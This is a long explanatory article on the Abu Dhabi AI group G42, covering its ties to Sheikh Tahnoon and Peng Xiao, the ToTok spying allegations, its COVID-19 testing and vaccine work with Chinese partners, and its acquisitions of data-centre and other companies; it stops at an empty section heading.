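# Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed and the founding and rise of G42

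## How G42 began: Sheikh Tahnoon, Peng Xiao and the ToTok affair, 2018 to 2020

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is an artificial intelligence and cloud computing group in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It started in 2018, and its companies now work in fields including data centres, health care and mapping. According to its home page, *Invent a Better Everyday*, the group has a workforce of more than 23,000 people and a presence in over 30 countries. The chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The chief executive is Peng Xiao, a software executive who made his career in the United States before moving to the Gulf.

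G42 first drew wide notice outside the region in December 2019 because of ToTok, a free calling app that US officials described as an Emirati spying tool. The affair raised lasting questions about how far G42 is an arm of the state rather than a business.

### Abu Dhabi and its national security adviser

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates under hereditary rulers. The Al Nahyan family rules Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, which has nearly all the oil and whose ruler has always been president of the federation. When G42 started, Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed was president, but he had had a stroke in January 2014, and his half-brother Mohamed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi, ran the country from day to day. Mohamed became president in 2022.

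In October 2017 the federal government launched a national strategy to make the UAE a world leader in AI by 2031. It planned to bring AI into hospitals, schools, transport, energy and government services, and the UAE became the first country to appoint a minister of state for artificial intelligence. G42 began the following year, offering the kind of systems the strategy called for.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, counts Tahnoon and three other full brothers of President Mohamed among the president's most prominent advisers. It lists their posts as foreign affairs, presidential affairs, intelligence and, in Tahnoon's case, national security. He became deputy national security adviser in 2013. In 2016 Sheikh Khalifa promoted him from deputy to adviser, a post that answers straight to the head of the Supreme Council for National Security, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh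 Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (July 2026). Mohamed made him a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi in 2023. He held both offices in October 2026, when he met an American venture capitalist to discuss working together (The National, *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow*, 2026).

His business posts are just as large. By 2021 he chaired:

- ADQ, a state holding company worth about $110 billion
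- First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's biggest lender
- Royal Group, a private conglomerate
- International Holding Company, a listed one

In 2023 he also became chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund (a state fund that invests public money) of about $790 billion. TIME magazine values the whole portfolio, including G42, at $1.5 trillion. A commentary in ThePrint, an Indian news site, pointed out that Mohamed had several brothers to choose from and gave Tahnoon both the most sensitive foreign-policy files and an extensive group of businesses to oversee.

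When G42 was founded in 2018, Tahnoon was already national security adviser, but he was not yet deputy ruler or chairman of the Investment Authority.

Sheikh Tahnoon "epitomises the blurring lines between business and politics in the Gulf", according to Middle East Eye's *UAE security chief takes helm of Abu Dhabi's $700bn wealth fund*. A technology company that wants to grow on government work usually has to persuade a ministry, a regulator, investors and perhaps a security service worried about who will hold the data, all with separate interests. In Abu Dhabi the same man chairs the company, advises the president on security and chairs some of the largest pools of capital. He also chairs the council that makes the emirate's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to Outlook India's profile. Outsiders therefore have little means of telling whether G42 wins a contract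 or an asset for commercial or political reasons.

The same overlap affects data. In 2023, Bill Marczak, a senior research fellow at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, asked in comments to The Wire China, a business magazine, whether what a partner gives G42 serves only the company or also the intelligence services. Tahnoon's offices make that a reasonable question, but they do not establish whether the intelligence services benefit. Ruling families in the Gulf have owned banks and conglomerates for decades, and Tahnoon founded a bank in 1992, long before he held a security post.

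### The founding

G42's name comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's 1979 comic science-fiction novel, in which a giant computer works for millions of years to find that the answer to the ultimate question of life is 42.

The earliest public records of G42 are in the company register of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, an economic free zone in the capital with its own business law. According to a January 2020 Associated Press report, the filings there listed one director for G42, Hamad Khalfan al-Shamsi, whom Marczak identified as the public relations manager of Tahnoon's office.

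If Marczak has identified the right man, al-Shamsi's listing as a director in the filings links G42 to Tahnoon's office. It doesn't show who put up the money, because a company's directors manage it but don't necessarily own it.

Published accounts of G42's ownership are thin and don't quite match. Gordon (2023), in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, calls Tahnoon the chair and controlling shareholder, while Asia Times describes the company as "owned by" him. These claims differ because a controlling shareholder can have partners, and G42 has had outside shareholders since 2020, among them the sovereign fund Mubadala. Neither account gives a breakdown of the stakes.

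Accounts also differ on who founded the company. The Wire China names Tahnoon, while other profiles name Peng. Both could be right in a loose sense, if Tahnoon supplied the authority and capital and Peng built the business, but nobody has published a founding document that would settle the question.

### Peng Xiao, Pegasus and DarkMatter

Peng went to college and graduate school in the United States. He then spent a decade at MicroStrategy, a listed business-software company in Virginia, where he rose to chief technology officer and chief information officer, according to his biography in G42's *Find out more about us, our people, and our vision of AI*.

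In 2015 Peng Xiao became chief executive of Pegasus, an Emirati data analysis company unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name. That year Pegasus opened a subsidiary in Beijing with Peng as executive director. In 2017 Pegasus and Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, agreed to develop technology for smart cities and public safety together. The Wire China traced the subsidiary through corporate records but could not establish what it did.

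Critics often bring up Peng's time at Pegasus, which belonged to DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company. DarkMatter recruited people from Israel and former staff of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. A Reuters investigation found that former American intelligence officials had helped develop a system that was later used against opponents of the Emirati government. Chris Bing, one of the Reuters reporters, described the Americans' role on the cybersecurity podcast Malicious Life, in the episode *ToTok, Part 3*. By the end of 2019 the FBI was reportedly looking into DarkMatter for possible cybercrimes.

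Running a data analysis subsidiary is different from running a hacking operation, and neither The Wire China nor the Associated Press accuses Peng of taking part in the hacking. But his years at Pegasus do show that G42's chief executive came from the Emirati security industry.

At some point Peng also gave up his US citizenship and became a citizen of the UAE, which naturalises few foreigners. The New York Times reported the change in November 2023, in an article that also disclosed a classified CIA profile of him. The profile's conclusions are not public, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Two days after the article came out, Peng confirmed his change of citizenship on a conference stage in Abu Dhabi. Gordon reports that Peng said of his arrival almost nine years earlier, "I was answering a call to action from this nation", and that he was very happy to take its citizenship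 given the work he was doing there.

### What ToTok was

ToTok offered free text messages, voice calls and video calls. Dozens of apps did the same in most countries, but the UAE authorities had long blocked internet calling. FaceTime was missing from iPhones sold there, and calls on WhatsApp and Skype did not connect. The great majority of the 9.4 million residents were foreigners, many with families abroad, so labourers and diplomats alike wanted a free calling app that worked. State-linked media promoted ToTok to them.

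Giacomo Ziani, a 32-year-old from Venice, was ToTok's co-founder and public face. He told the Associated Press that the app had quickly won approval from the telecoms regulator, which bigger rivals had sought for years without success. His explanation was that the two companies controlling the telecoms market, both majority-owned by the government, would lose less call revenue to a small newcomer than to WhatsApp. That is plausible for a small app, but less so for one with millions of users.

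ToTok's technology was Chinese. Its executives said they had used the work of Beijing Yeecall Interactive Network Technology, a company founded by two former Huawei executives. That company's app, YeeCall, offered free video calls. Patrick Wardle, a former NSA hacker who examined ToTok for the New York Times, found what looked like a copy of YeeCall with small changes for English and Arabic speakers. Ziani's co-founder, Long Ruan, had spent four years at YeeCall, the last two as chief operating officer.

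G42 was also behind ToTok. In *Season 3 / Episode 75* of the Malicious Life podcast, Marczak said that the developers had first called the app "Group 42 IM" and that the same team was probably behind both names. Ziani's LinkedIn page listed an earlier job as marketing and communications manager at Group 42. Marczak thought it very unlikely that ToTok was an ordinary start-up, because he found no trace of its founders discussing the idea beforehand.

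### The accusation and the removals

On 22 December 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using ToTok to track its users' conversations, locations, images and other data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Popular United Arab Emirates chat app ToTok is a government spy tool* (2019), the New York Times based its report on US officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment and on its own investigation.

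By then Google and Apple had already removed the app from their stores, on 19 and 20 December respectively, after questions from the newspaper. It had passed five million downloads on Google's store alone, and one tracking firm ranked it among the most downloaded social apps in the United States the week before the article appeared. Apple told Fortune that it was investigating. Google replied that it takes reports of privacy violations seriously and acts when it finds one. Neither company confirmed any spying in those replies. ToTok blamed a "technical issue" and pointed out that the app was still available from Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo. The app returned to Google's store on 3 January 2020 and disappeared again on 15 February.

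US embassy and consular staff in the UAE received orders to delete ToTok from government devices. An American diplomat who spoke anonymously told the Associated Press that the orders came only after the article, so they are weak independent evidence for its claims.

### What the registry shows, and what rests on unnamed officials

The evidence about ToTok varies widely in reliability. The most reliable is the company register, which listed Group 42 as ToTok's sole shareholder. Ziani said there was another substantial investor, whom he declined to name.

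Three companies had a visible link to the app. Each company's filings list a director's name, and Marczak worked out who that person was.

| Company | Link to the app | Marczak's identification of its sole director |
|---|---|---|
| Group 42 | Sole registered shareholder of ToTok | Public relations manager of Tahnoon's office |
| Breej Holding | Developer named in Apple's store | A relative of Tahnoon |
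| ToTok Technology | Named in the app's security certificates | An executive at Royal Group, Tahnoon's conglomerate |

Marczak made the Breej identification by matching a birth date in a voter record with one in sports coverage, so it is a careful inference rather than something stated in the filings. None of the three entries names Tahnoon. The register listed Group 42 and Breej as separate companies with different directors, and Marczak treats them as separate in the Malicious Life episode, although its narrator says that Group 42 renamed itself Breej.

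Entries for ToTok and Breej disappeared from the online database after the app came under suspicion, then reappeared on the evening after an Associated Press reporter asked about them. A spokeswoman for the free zone blamed a "data migration" problem.

The register supports the claim that G42 owned ToTok on paper and, combined with Marczak's identifications, a connection to Tahnoon's circle. It contains nothing about what anyone did with users' data. The public account of that comes from unnamed US officials describing a classified assessment. They may well have been right. Marczak, working without classified material, thought the app amounted to getting people to install the spyware themselves. But the central accusation, that the state collected and used the data, has never been publicly proven in the way the ownership has.

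Wardle's technical analysis sits between the two, and both sides have quoted it. He found that ToTok "simply does what it claims to do", with no malware, no hidden entrance and no exploit (a trick that uses a software flaw to break in). Ziani used that line as a clean bill of health. The next part of Wardle's analysis, which Ziani left out, says that if the spying claims are true, this very ordinariness was "the genius of the whole mass surveillance operation". Paganini (2019), in *UAE government denies using ToTok for mass surveillance*, sets out the method as Wardle imagined it:

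1. Ban the popular calling apps.
2. Build a free one that does the same job.
3. Get it into Apple's store, which will approve it because there is nothing wrong with the code.
4. Post fake reviews and recommendations.
5. Wait for people to install it.

Users then hand over the microphone, photographs, contacts and location by tapping "allow", as they do for many other apps.

Examining an app on a phone can show which data the app gathers and sends, but not who reads the data once they reach the operator's servers. Wardle's finding is what one would expect from either an honest calling app or a well-designed surveillance tool, so it does very little to show which one ToTok was. On this evidence, the differences between ToTok and WhatsApp are who owned ToTok and how it got permission to operate.

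### The denials

Ziani and Ruan called the allegations "vicious rumours" in a statement printed by Gulf Business (2019). Ziani told the Associated Press that ToTok did not collect conversation data and asked for no more access than other communication apps do. He blamed the criticism on professional jealousy and US-China trade tensions, but offered no evidence for either. He also said he had not known of any links between Tahnoon and the companies around ToTok, or that people at the firm that invested in the app had a DarkMatter background. If that is true, his assurances about the app are less reliable, because he would not have been in a position to know what others did with the data.

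The telecoms regulator replied that its privacy standards applied to all certified apps, and The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, quoted it as naming ToTok among them. The regulator said Emirati law prohibits "any kind of data breach and unlawful interception". Interception that the security services carry out with legal authority would not be unlawful, so the statement could be accurate even if the accusation were true.

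### Was G42 connected to DarkMatter?

The New York Times tied Breej Holding to DarkMatter. The evidence linking G42 itself to DarkMatter is mostly that some people worked for both. Peng had run Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary, for years, and other staff made the same move to G42. The Wire China found in 2023 that the chief technology officer of Presight, G42's data analytics company, had worked at both Pegasus and MicroStrategy. It also found that the general manager of one of G42's Chinese subsidiaries was also the supervisor of the Beijing company that Pegasus had set up in 2015.

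Marczak made a stronger claim on the podcast Malicious Life. He said that after the Reuters reporting, the Emirati authorities apparently broke up DarkMatter and sent its units to various other companies, and that G42 appears to have received one of them. If so, G42 inherited part of the firm as an organisation, rather than just hiring some of its former employees. Marczak hedged both points, but the podcast's narrator stated them without hedging and also described G42 as largely made up of government hackers, which goes well beyond anything Marczak says in the episode.

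DarkMatter denied any part in ToTok. It told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations of abuse, that it had no knowledge of the company or persons responsible for the app (*DarkMatter response 5.2.20*, 2020). This is hard to accept as written, because the chief executive of the app's sole registered shareholder used to run a DarkMatter subsidiary.

G42 replied to the Associated Press in one sentence: "G42 has no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever". This may be correct if it refers only to ownership or contracts at the start of 2020, and no public filing contradicts it in that sense. But most people would take "whatsoever" to rule out any connection, which doesn't fit with Peng's career. G42 did not answer the Associated Press's further questions.

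## COVID-19 testing with BGI, 2020 to 2021

On 31 March 2020, G42 announced a COVID-19 testing laboratory in Masdar City, a planned district of Abu Dhabi. Its partner was BGI, a genomics group based in Shenzhen, China. The companies said they had built the laboratory in 14 days. According to Gulf Today, they said it could process "tens of thousands" of tests a day and was the first of that size outside China.

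BGI began in 1999 as a state-backed laboratory working on the Human Genome Project and later became a private company. G42 dates the partnership to December 2019, when Abu Dhabi's health department announced a programme to study the population's genomes. The two companies were therefore working together on genetics before they began COVID-19 testing.

### How the laboratory worked

The laboratory ran RT-PCR tests, short for reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction. The National explained the method when the laboratory opened:

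1. A health worker takes a swab from the nose or throat.
2. Laboratory staff strip the sample down to its genetic material. The coronavirus carries its code as RNA, a single-stranded molecule.
3. They convert the RNA into DNA.
4. They add short pieces of DNA that stick to chosen sections of the viral code, then heat and cool the mixture repeatedly to make copies of those sections.
5. As the copies build up, they release a fluorescent dye. If the dye shows, the test is positive.

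BGI supplied the test kits and its experience fighting the outbreak in China. G42 ran the laboratory with BGI and had the support of the UAE's leaders, whom Peng Xiao thanked in the announcement. G42 is an AI company, but it did not describe any of its own software in that announcement. It was more specific about its role in a later testing method, for which it developed the automation, sample processing and reporting.

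The companies said the laboratory could run "tens of thousands" of tests a day. At 20,000 a day, it would have taken 11 days to match the roughly 220,000 tests that the whole country had carried out by the end of March.

Figures for the tests the laboratory ran are scarce. The best comes from G42's *Biogenix Labs collaborates with ADQCC to provide Proficiency Testing for COVID-19 PCR*, which reports that Biogenix had processed more than 600,000 samples. Biogenix is a G42 laboratory in Masdar City with the same stated capacity, so it is probably the BGI laboratory under another name. The notice is undated, but it mentions a method that G42 announced on 9 June 2020, ten weeks after the laboratory opened. If Biogenix had been running since March, it averaged fewer than 9,000 samples a day. The capacity figure may still be accurate, since a laboratory can be short of samples or slow to start,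 but this average is a reason not to read capacity as a count of tests.

By October 2020 the UAE, a country of 9 million people, had conducted over 11 million tests, according to the Associated Press article *US warned Nevada not to use Chinese COVID tests from UAE*. It is unclear how many of those tests went through G42.

### A British method and a Chinese vaccine

The method of 9 June came from a partnership between G42 and Oxford Nanopore Technologies, a British maker of DNA sequencing machines. Their test, LamPORE, copies the virus's genetic code at one steady temperature instead of heating and cooling it, and then a sequencing machine reads the copies. G42 expected to increase testing to hundreds of thousands of samples a day in Abu Dhabi. The Biogenix notice shows that its laboratory used LamPORE but does not give the number of samples tested with it. Biogenix also took on a supervisory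 role, preparing samples that over 15 government and private laboratories tested to check their own accuracy.

G42 then moved from testing to vaccines. In July 2020, a late-stage trial of two vaccines from Sinopharm, a Chinese state-owned pharmaceutical company, began in the UAE. Both were inactivated vaccines, made from virus that is grown and then chemically disabled. Al Kaabi, Zhang and colleagues published the results in JAMA, an American medical journal, as *Effect of 2 Inactivated SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines* (2021). Peng co-wrote the paper, as did the chief executive and the chief research officer of G42 Healthcare, the group's health business.

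The results cover 40,382 adults in the UAE and Bahrain who had at least one injection. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the vaccines or to a control injection containing only the aluminium compound that vaccine makers add to strengthen the immune response. Neither participants nor investigators knew who had received what. Everyone was due two injections, 21 days apart, and the main analysis counted symptomatic infections from 14 days after the second.

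| Group | People in the main analysis | Symptomatic cases | Cases per 1,000 person-years | Efficacy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan institute's vaccine | 12,743 | 26 | 12.1 | 72.8% (58.1 to 82.4) |
| Beijing institute's vaccine | 12,726 | 21 | 9.8 | 78.1% (64.8 to 86.3) |
| Control | 12,737 | 95 | 44.7 | |

Efficacy here is the proportion by which a vaccine cut the rate of illness. For the Beijing vaccine it is 1 − 9.8/44.7, or about 78%.

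This is good evidence that both vaccines protected healthy, fairly young men for a few months. Participants were 36 on average, and 84% were men. Only 612 of the 38,206 people in the main analysis were 60 or older, and none of them fell ill, so the trial could not measure protection for the people most at risk from COVID-19. Only two cases were severe, both in the control group, and half the participants had been followed for 77 days or less. Sinopharm's institutes designed the trial, but the experts who judged each case did not know which injection the patient had received.

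The UAE began giving frontline workers the Beijing vaccine on 14 September 2020 under an emergency authorisation, two months before the trial's first interim analysis. A follow-up study, *The incidence of COVID-19 infection following emergency use authorization of BBIBP-CORV*, tracked 11,322 of them and put their risk of symptomatic infection at just under 1%. It had no unvaccinated comparison group, so it provides little evidence of how much of that low risk was due to the vaccine.

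In March 2021 G42 and Sinopharm announced a joint venture to make the Beijing vaccine in the UAE under the name Hayat-Vax. The Emirati drug maker Julphar was already producing it at an initial capacity of 2 million doses a month. The partners planned to open a plant in Abu Dhabi that year that would eventually make 200 million doses a year, more than eight times Julphar's initial capacity. The Emirati and Chinese foreign ministers attended the announcement, and Arab News' *New Abu Dhabi plant to make COVID-19 vaccine from China’s Sinopharm* (2021) described the project as an expansion of Chinese diplomacy in the Gulf. In January 2023 the venture, by then called Hayat Biotech, signed a research agreement with the Department of Health – Abu Dhabi, according to the department's *DoH and Hayat Biotech sign MoU* (2023).

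### From virus tests to a national genome database

The genetics work that had brought G42 and BGI together continued alongside the testing, partly in the same building. In the pilot phase of the Emirati Genome Programme, G42 Healthcare used DNA from 1,000 Emiratis to build a reference genome, a standard sequence that scientists compare with the DNA of individuals. When the programme called for volunteers, the Biogenix laboratory became one of its collection sites, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *UAE nationals urged to participate in genomics programme*. Walid Zaher, G42 Healthcare's chief research officer, told The National that the target was "a fully sequenced population, not just a sample population" (*Emiratis urged to submit DNA samples for genome project*).

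The programme had more than 800,000 samples by April 2025 and reached one million participants in November 2026, according to The National's *UAE approves national genomics masterplan to bring personalised medicine to all citizens* (2026). A database for approved researchers holds about 950,000 whole genomes, along with more than two billion clinical records and insurance claims, according to Al Bayan's *الجينوم الإماراتي.. من فك الشفرة الوراثية إلى استشراف مستقبل الرعاية الوقائية* (2026), a state news agency report.

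The National estimated in *Personalised medicine a step closer as 800,000 Emiratis contribute to genome programme* (2025) that the UAE has only about a million citizens. The government still lists reaching every citizen as a goal, so either that estimate is low or some of the programme's participants are not Emirati.

M42, the health company that absorbed G42 Healthcare, carries out the programme. Al Bayan reports that the data is stored in a state-controlled cloud isolated from outside networks, and that researchers see it only after identifying details are removed. Participation is voluntary. Even so, few companies have handled genetic data on most of a country's citizens, and the early partner in that work was BGI, the company whose access to genetic data most worried the United States.

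### The Nevada kits

G42's first serious challenge in the United States came in Nevada, which had closed the Las Vegas casinos that support its economy and was desperately short of COVID-19 tests. Jim Murren, a former head of the casino company MGM, chaired a task force of business leaders raising aid for the state. He and G42 first discussed how to bring concerts and sport back to Las Vegas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Las Vegas needed help testing for coronavirus* (2020).

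In late March 2020, Murren forwarded an email from Peng to the governor's office. He wrote that the Emiratis were offering help as a public service and because they saw a future investment opportunity. "They have unlimited capital and would be incredibly flexible on terms," he added. The Associated Press obtained the emails through a public records request.

Peng proposed a ready-made laboratory like the one in Masdar City. The Hill's *US officials warned Nevada not to use donated Chinese COVID-19 test* gives the laboratory's capacity as 10,000 to 50,000 tests a day. The Hill was summarising the Associated Press, which attributes that range to BGI's description of the laboratories it sells around the world. The UAE also donated 250,000 test kits, a gift Murren valued at $15 million to $20 million.

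The task force announced the partnership on 18 April. Two days later William Puff, a Homeland Security official at the US embassy in Abu Dhabi, emailed Nevada with three objections:

- **Accuracy.** Puff wrote that G42's tests were "closer to 60% accurate", against the 90% that G42 claimed.
- **Privacy.** The embassy was worried about what would happen to patients' information and samples.
- **China.** It was also concerned about G42's relationship with BGI and the Chinese government.

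He added that the State Department had advised the embassy to decline testing from G42. The same day, the governor's chief of staff told University Medical Center in Las Vegas, which had received the supplies, to stop using them. Nevada also turned down the laboratory.

Puff gave no evidence for the accuracy figure, and the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared BGI's test for emergency use. The privacy objection is more serious, but it applies much more to the laboratory than to the kits. An RT-PCR test copies only the virus's genetic material, so the result contains nothing about the patient's genes. But the swab also picks up human cells, and whoever holds the sample could sequence their DNA. If a Las Vegas hospital had used BGI's chemicals on its own machines, it would have kept the samples. A laboratory set up and equipped by G42 and BGI would have made it much easier for outsiders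 to get samples or data. US intelligence agencies had warned that foreign powers could exploit test samples in this way, but they had published no evidence that anyone had.

BGI replied that it had no access to patient samples or data, that G42 had made the donation without its knowledge, and that it had never been in direct contact with Nevada. It also denied any government ownership or funding, although the US trade office found "evident links to the government" in a 2018 report because some BGI leaders had held government and Communist Party posts. G42 did not respond to the Associated Press. The Emirati government said that all genetic data stayed private and that BGI did not receive it.

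The US embassy in the UAE quietly refused free testing for its diplomats because of Chinese involvement, but US officials never warned the roughly 75,000 Americans living in the country, where BGI's tests were widely used. When the Associated Press asked about this in October 2020, the State Department replied that it had not considered the tests "a threat to safety". Concern about espionage could explain both decisions, since a diplomat's DNA is more useful to a foreign intelligence service than a shop worker's. If that was the concern, the department's statement about safety did not answer the question about privacy.

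Accounts differ on why the kits went unused. The hospital told the Associated Press that they did not work with its laboratory equipment, although it did use 20,000 sets of donated swabs and sample tubes. Murren said that state health officials had preferred to build a high-capacity laboratory themselves. Both may be true, but the best evidence of what decided the matter is the emails, which show that the governor's office cited Homeland Security on the day the warning arrived.

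Murren's public account of G42 also changed. In the task force's press release, he said that resources from G42 would "substantially increase" the state's testing. In May he told BuzzFeed News, for *To Build Its COVID-19 Task Force, Las Vegas Partnered With A Company*, that G42 had only brokered an introduction to the Emirati government, which sent the supplies. He said G42 had no part in the hospital's new laboratory, and that a proposed genomic study had not gone beyond discussion. He is probably right about the laboratory, because the hospital ran its own. But he understated G42's role in the rest, given that Peng had personally pitched for the work. When BuzzFeed News asked about ToTok, by then a common reason for Americans to distrust G42, Murren said he had never heard of it.

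California also turned down offers from G42 and BGI, partly over fears about Chinese access to patient data.

### What G42 gained, and the American listing of BGI

At home, the pandemic made G42 a supplier to the government in a field where it had barely existed a year earlier. The company gained laboratories, a vaccine venture and a central part in the genome programme, all of which depended on official approval. The state also used G42 in its diplomacy, which gave the company much better publicity abroad, where it was best known for a suspected spying app. The UAE worked with G42 and BGI to donate test kits for 500,000 people, worth $10 million, to the World Health Organization, according to the UAE government's *UAE Contributes 500,000 COVID-19 Testing Kits worth USD 10 Million*.

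One US official called BGI the "Huawei of genomics", according to Bloomberg's *Chinese genetic firm BGI raises White House ire*, and American officials warned Middle Eastern governments that Beijing could gain valuable personal data from its tests. In July 2020 the US Commerce Department added two BGI subsidiaries to its Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. The department alleged that their genetic analyses had helped China to repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. BGI said that one subsidiary had never done any business and that the other's work involved no abuses.

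The US Commerce Department added three more BGI units, including the group's main research arm, to its Entity List on 2 March 2023. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), the department cited a "significant risk" that their collection and analysis of genetic data would contribute to Chinese state surveillance, and a further risk that it would reach military programmes. BGI Group disagreed and suggested that misinformation had influenced the decision.

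The rule restricts what Americans may send to the listed BGI units, but not what others may buy from BGI. It contains no accusation against G42, and it allows case-by-case licences for goods needed to detect and treat infectious diseases. But it turned the fear behind the Nevada emails into a formal US government finding about G42's partner. The bureau that issued the rule also decides on export licences for advanced American chips, which G42 would soon need in very large numbers.

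## How G42 gathered Abu Dhabi's technology companies, 2019 to 2025

G42 also took over other companies during the pandemic. By the end of 2024 it had data centres, clinics, satellites and a cybersecurity firm. It acquired some of the most important of these from state bodies, which received shares in G42 instead of cash. In other cases G42 and a state body set up a joint venture.

This example of a share exchange uses invented numbers. Suppose G42 is worth $4 billion and a state fund owns a data centre company worth $1 billion. The fund gives G42 the company in return for new G42 shares, and ends up owning a fifth of a group worth $5 billion. G42 has grown by a quarter without spending any cash. Whether the fund got a fair deal depends on both valuations. If G42 was really worth only $2 billion beforehand, the fund should have received a third.

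### The exchange with Mubadala

The model case was a deal with Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund. On 2 November 2020, Mubadala announced in a statement on Zawya, a business news site, that it was giving G42 two companies it had spent a decade building, in return for a minority stake in G42. Injazat sold IT services, including cloud computing and cybersecurity, and Khazna leased data centre space in large blocks to big customers. Neither Mubadala nor G42 disclosed the size of the stake or the value of any of the companies.

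Earlier that year, the telecoms operator Du sold its 26% of Khazna for 800 million dirhams to Technology Holding Company, which already owned the other 74%, according to Khan's *Du signs Dh800m data centre stake sale deal with Technology Holding Company*. At that price, all of Khazna would have been worth about 3.1 billion dirhams, or $840 million. The shares alone were worth less, because the price also covered money that Khazna owed to its shareholders. Injazat had no comparable sale, and without a value for G42 itself there is no way to work out what stake Mubadala should have received.

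The missing number matters because Mubadala invests for the government of Abu Dhabi. In the exchange, the government gave up control of both companies for a minority share in a private group whose controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon. The public may have gained a lot, since G42 has grown enormously, but nobody outside the deal can check whether it did.

### The other companies

G42 had started on joint ventures a year earlier, in December 2019, when it agreed to form Adalytyx with ADDH, the state holding company that later became ADQ and that Tahnoon chaired by 2021. In January 2020 G42 bought Bayanat, a mapping company. AIQ, a venture with the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC), followed in October 2020 to develop AI for the oil and gas industry. ADNOC took 60% and G42 40%. Khan reported in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42* that ADNOC brought its expertise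 and a vast amount of data. A software firm can't easily buy an oil company's data, which is a good reason to form a venture instead of buying a company.

In April 2021 the American private equity firm Silver Lake made a "substantial investment" in G42 on undisclosed terms (Silver Lake, 2021). The Wall Street Journal put it at about $800 million, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Silver Lake's co-chief executive, Egon Durban, joined the G42 board. The investment gave G42 cash to expand and a well-known American backer 16 months after the ToTok affair.

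A larger merger followed in October 2022, when G42 Healthcare, whose business included the COVID-19 testing laboratories, agreed to combine with Mubadala's health company to form M42. M42 now has over 20,000 employees and more than 480 clinics in 26 countries. If G42's workforce of more than 23,000 includes M42's employees, most of the group's staff work in health care.

In October 2023 G42 merged its cloud business with Injazat and Inception, its AI research company, to form Core42. Two months earlier Inception had launched Jais, a large language model that works in Arabic and English, with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and Cerebras, an American chip company. Training on both languages helps because there is far less Arabic text online than English. G42 made Inception a separate company again in 2024, and Inception has continued to develop Jais.

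G42 moved further into space and security in October 2024. Bayanat merged with the satellite operator Yahsat to form Space42, and G42 announced that it was buying CPX, which provides cybersecurity to government bodies and critical infrastructure.

By 2026 G42 Holding stood above these main companies:

| Company | What it does | How it joined or took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Khazna | Data centres | Exchange with Mubadala, 2020 |
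| Core42 | Cloud computing | Merger of G42 Cloud, Injazat and Inception, 2023 |
| Inception | AI models and applications | Separated from Core42, 2024 |
| Presight | Data analytics | Built within G42; listed in 2023 |
| AIQ | AI for oil and gas | Venture with ADNOC, 2020; under Presight since 2024 |
| M42 | Health care and genomics | Merger with Mubadala Health, agreed in 2022 |
| Space42 | Satellites and mapping | Merger of Bayanat and Yahsat, 2024; listed |
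| CPX | Cybersecurity | Purchase announced in 2024 |
| Astra Tech | Consumer apps | G42 led a $500 million funding round, 2022 |
| Analog | Edge computing, which processes data close to where devices collect it | G42 investment, 2024 |

Astra Tech owns Botim, a messaging and calling app, so G42 has an interest in that business again.

### Khazna from 2020 to 2025

Khazna is the best example of G42 expanding a company it had acquired. In 2020 Khazna's data centres could supply 40 megawatts of electricity to computers, which is how the industry measures capacity. In October 2021 G42 and Etisalat (now e&), the UAE's largest telecoms company, agreed to merge their data centres under the Khazna name. The deal combined 12 centres and gave G42 60% of the business and Etisalat 40%, according to Khazna Data Centers' *Etisalat Group and G42 join forces* (2021). Etisalat contributed buildings and equipment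 in exchange for its share, much as Mubadala had.

Khazna had another 13 centres under construction when the companies completed the merger in June 2022, Jain (2022) reported in *UAE telecom operator e& and G42 merge data centres under Khazna*. It passed its target of 300 megawatts by the end of 2023, according to MEED, a Middle East business publication. Some of that growth came from putting existing centres under one name, and some came from new construction. In 2025 Khazna counted 30 centres in operation.

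In February 2025 Etisalat agreed to sell its 40% for $2.2 billion. The stock market disclosure that Reddy, in *e& to sell 40% stake in Khazna for $2.2 billion*, describes names G42 and Khazna's holding company as the other parties. Dividing the price by the share sold gives a value for the whole company:

$2.2 billion ÷ 0.40 = $5.5 billion

That is more than six times the value implied by du's sale in 2020. Most of the increase reflects growth in Khazna's capacity. The price per megawatt was about $21 million in 2020 and $18 million or less in 2025. The comparison is rough, since the 2020 price included loans and the 2025 price also covered centres that Khazna had yet to finish, but it doesn't suggest that buyers were paying much more per megawatt.

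The $5.5 billion figure is weak evidence of what Khazna would fetch on an open market. It comes from one negotiated sale to a group led by the company's majority owner, and neither side reported a rival bid. G42 may have paid extra to make it easier to bring in new investors. Etisalat stayed on as a major tenant, so its rent could have raised or lowered the price. The federal government owns most of Etisalat, so this was another deal between a state-controlled company and a group the state favours.

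Etisalat carried its stake in Khazna at a much lower value in its books. It expected a gain of $1.4 billion before tax and royalties, which implies a book value of about $0.8 billion for the stake, or $2 billion for all of Khazna. Book values often lag behind market values, so this doesn't show that G42 overpaid.

Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI fund that Tahnoon also heads, took minority stakes in Khazna as Etisalat left. According to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, the size of neither stake was disclosed.

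### Who pays Presight

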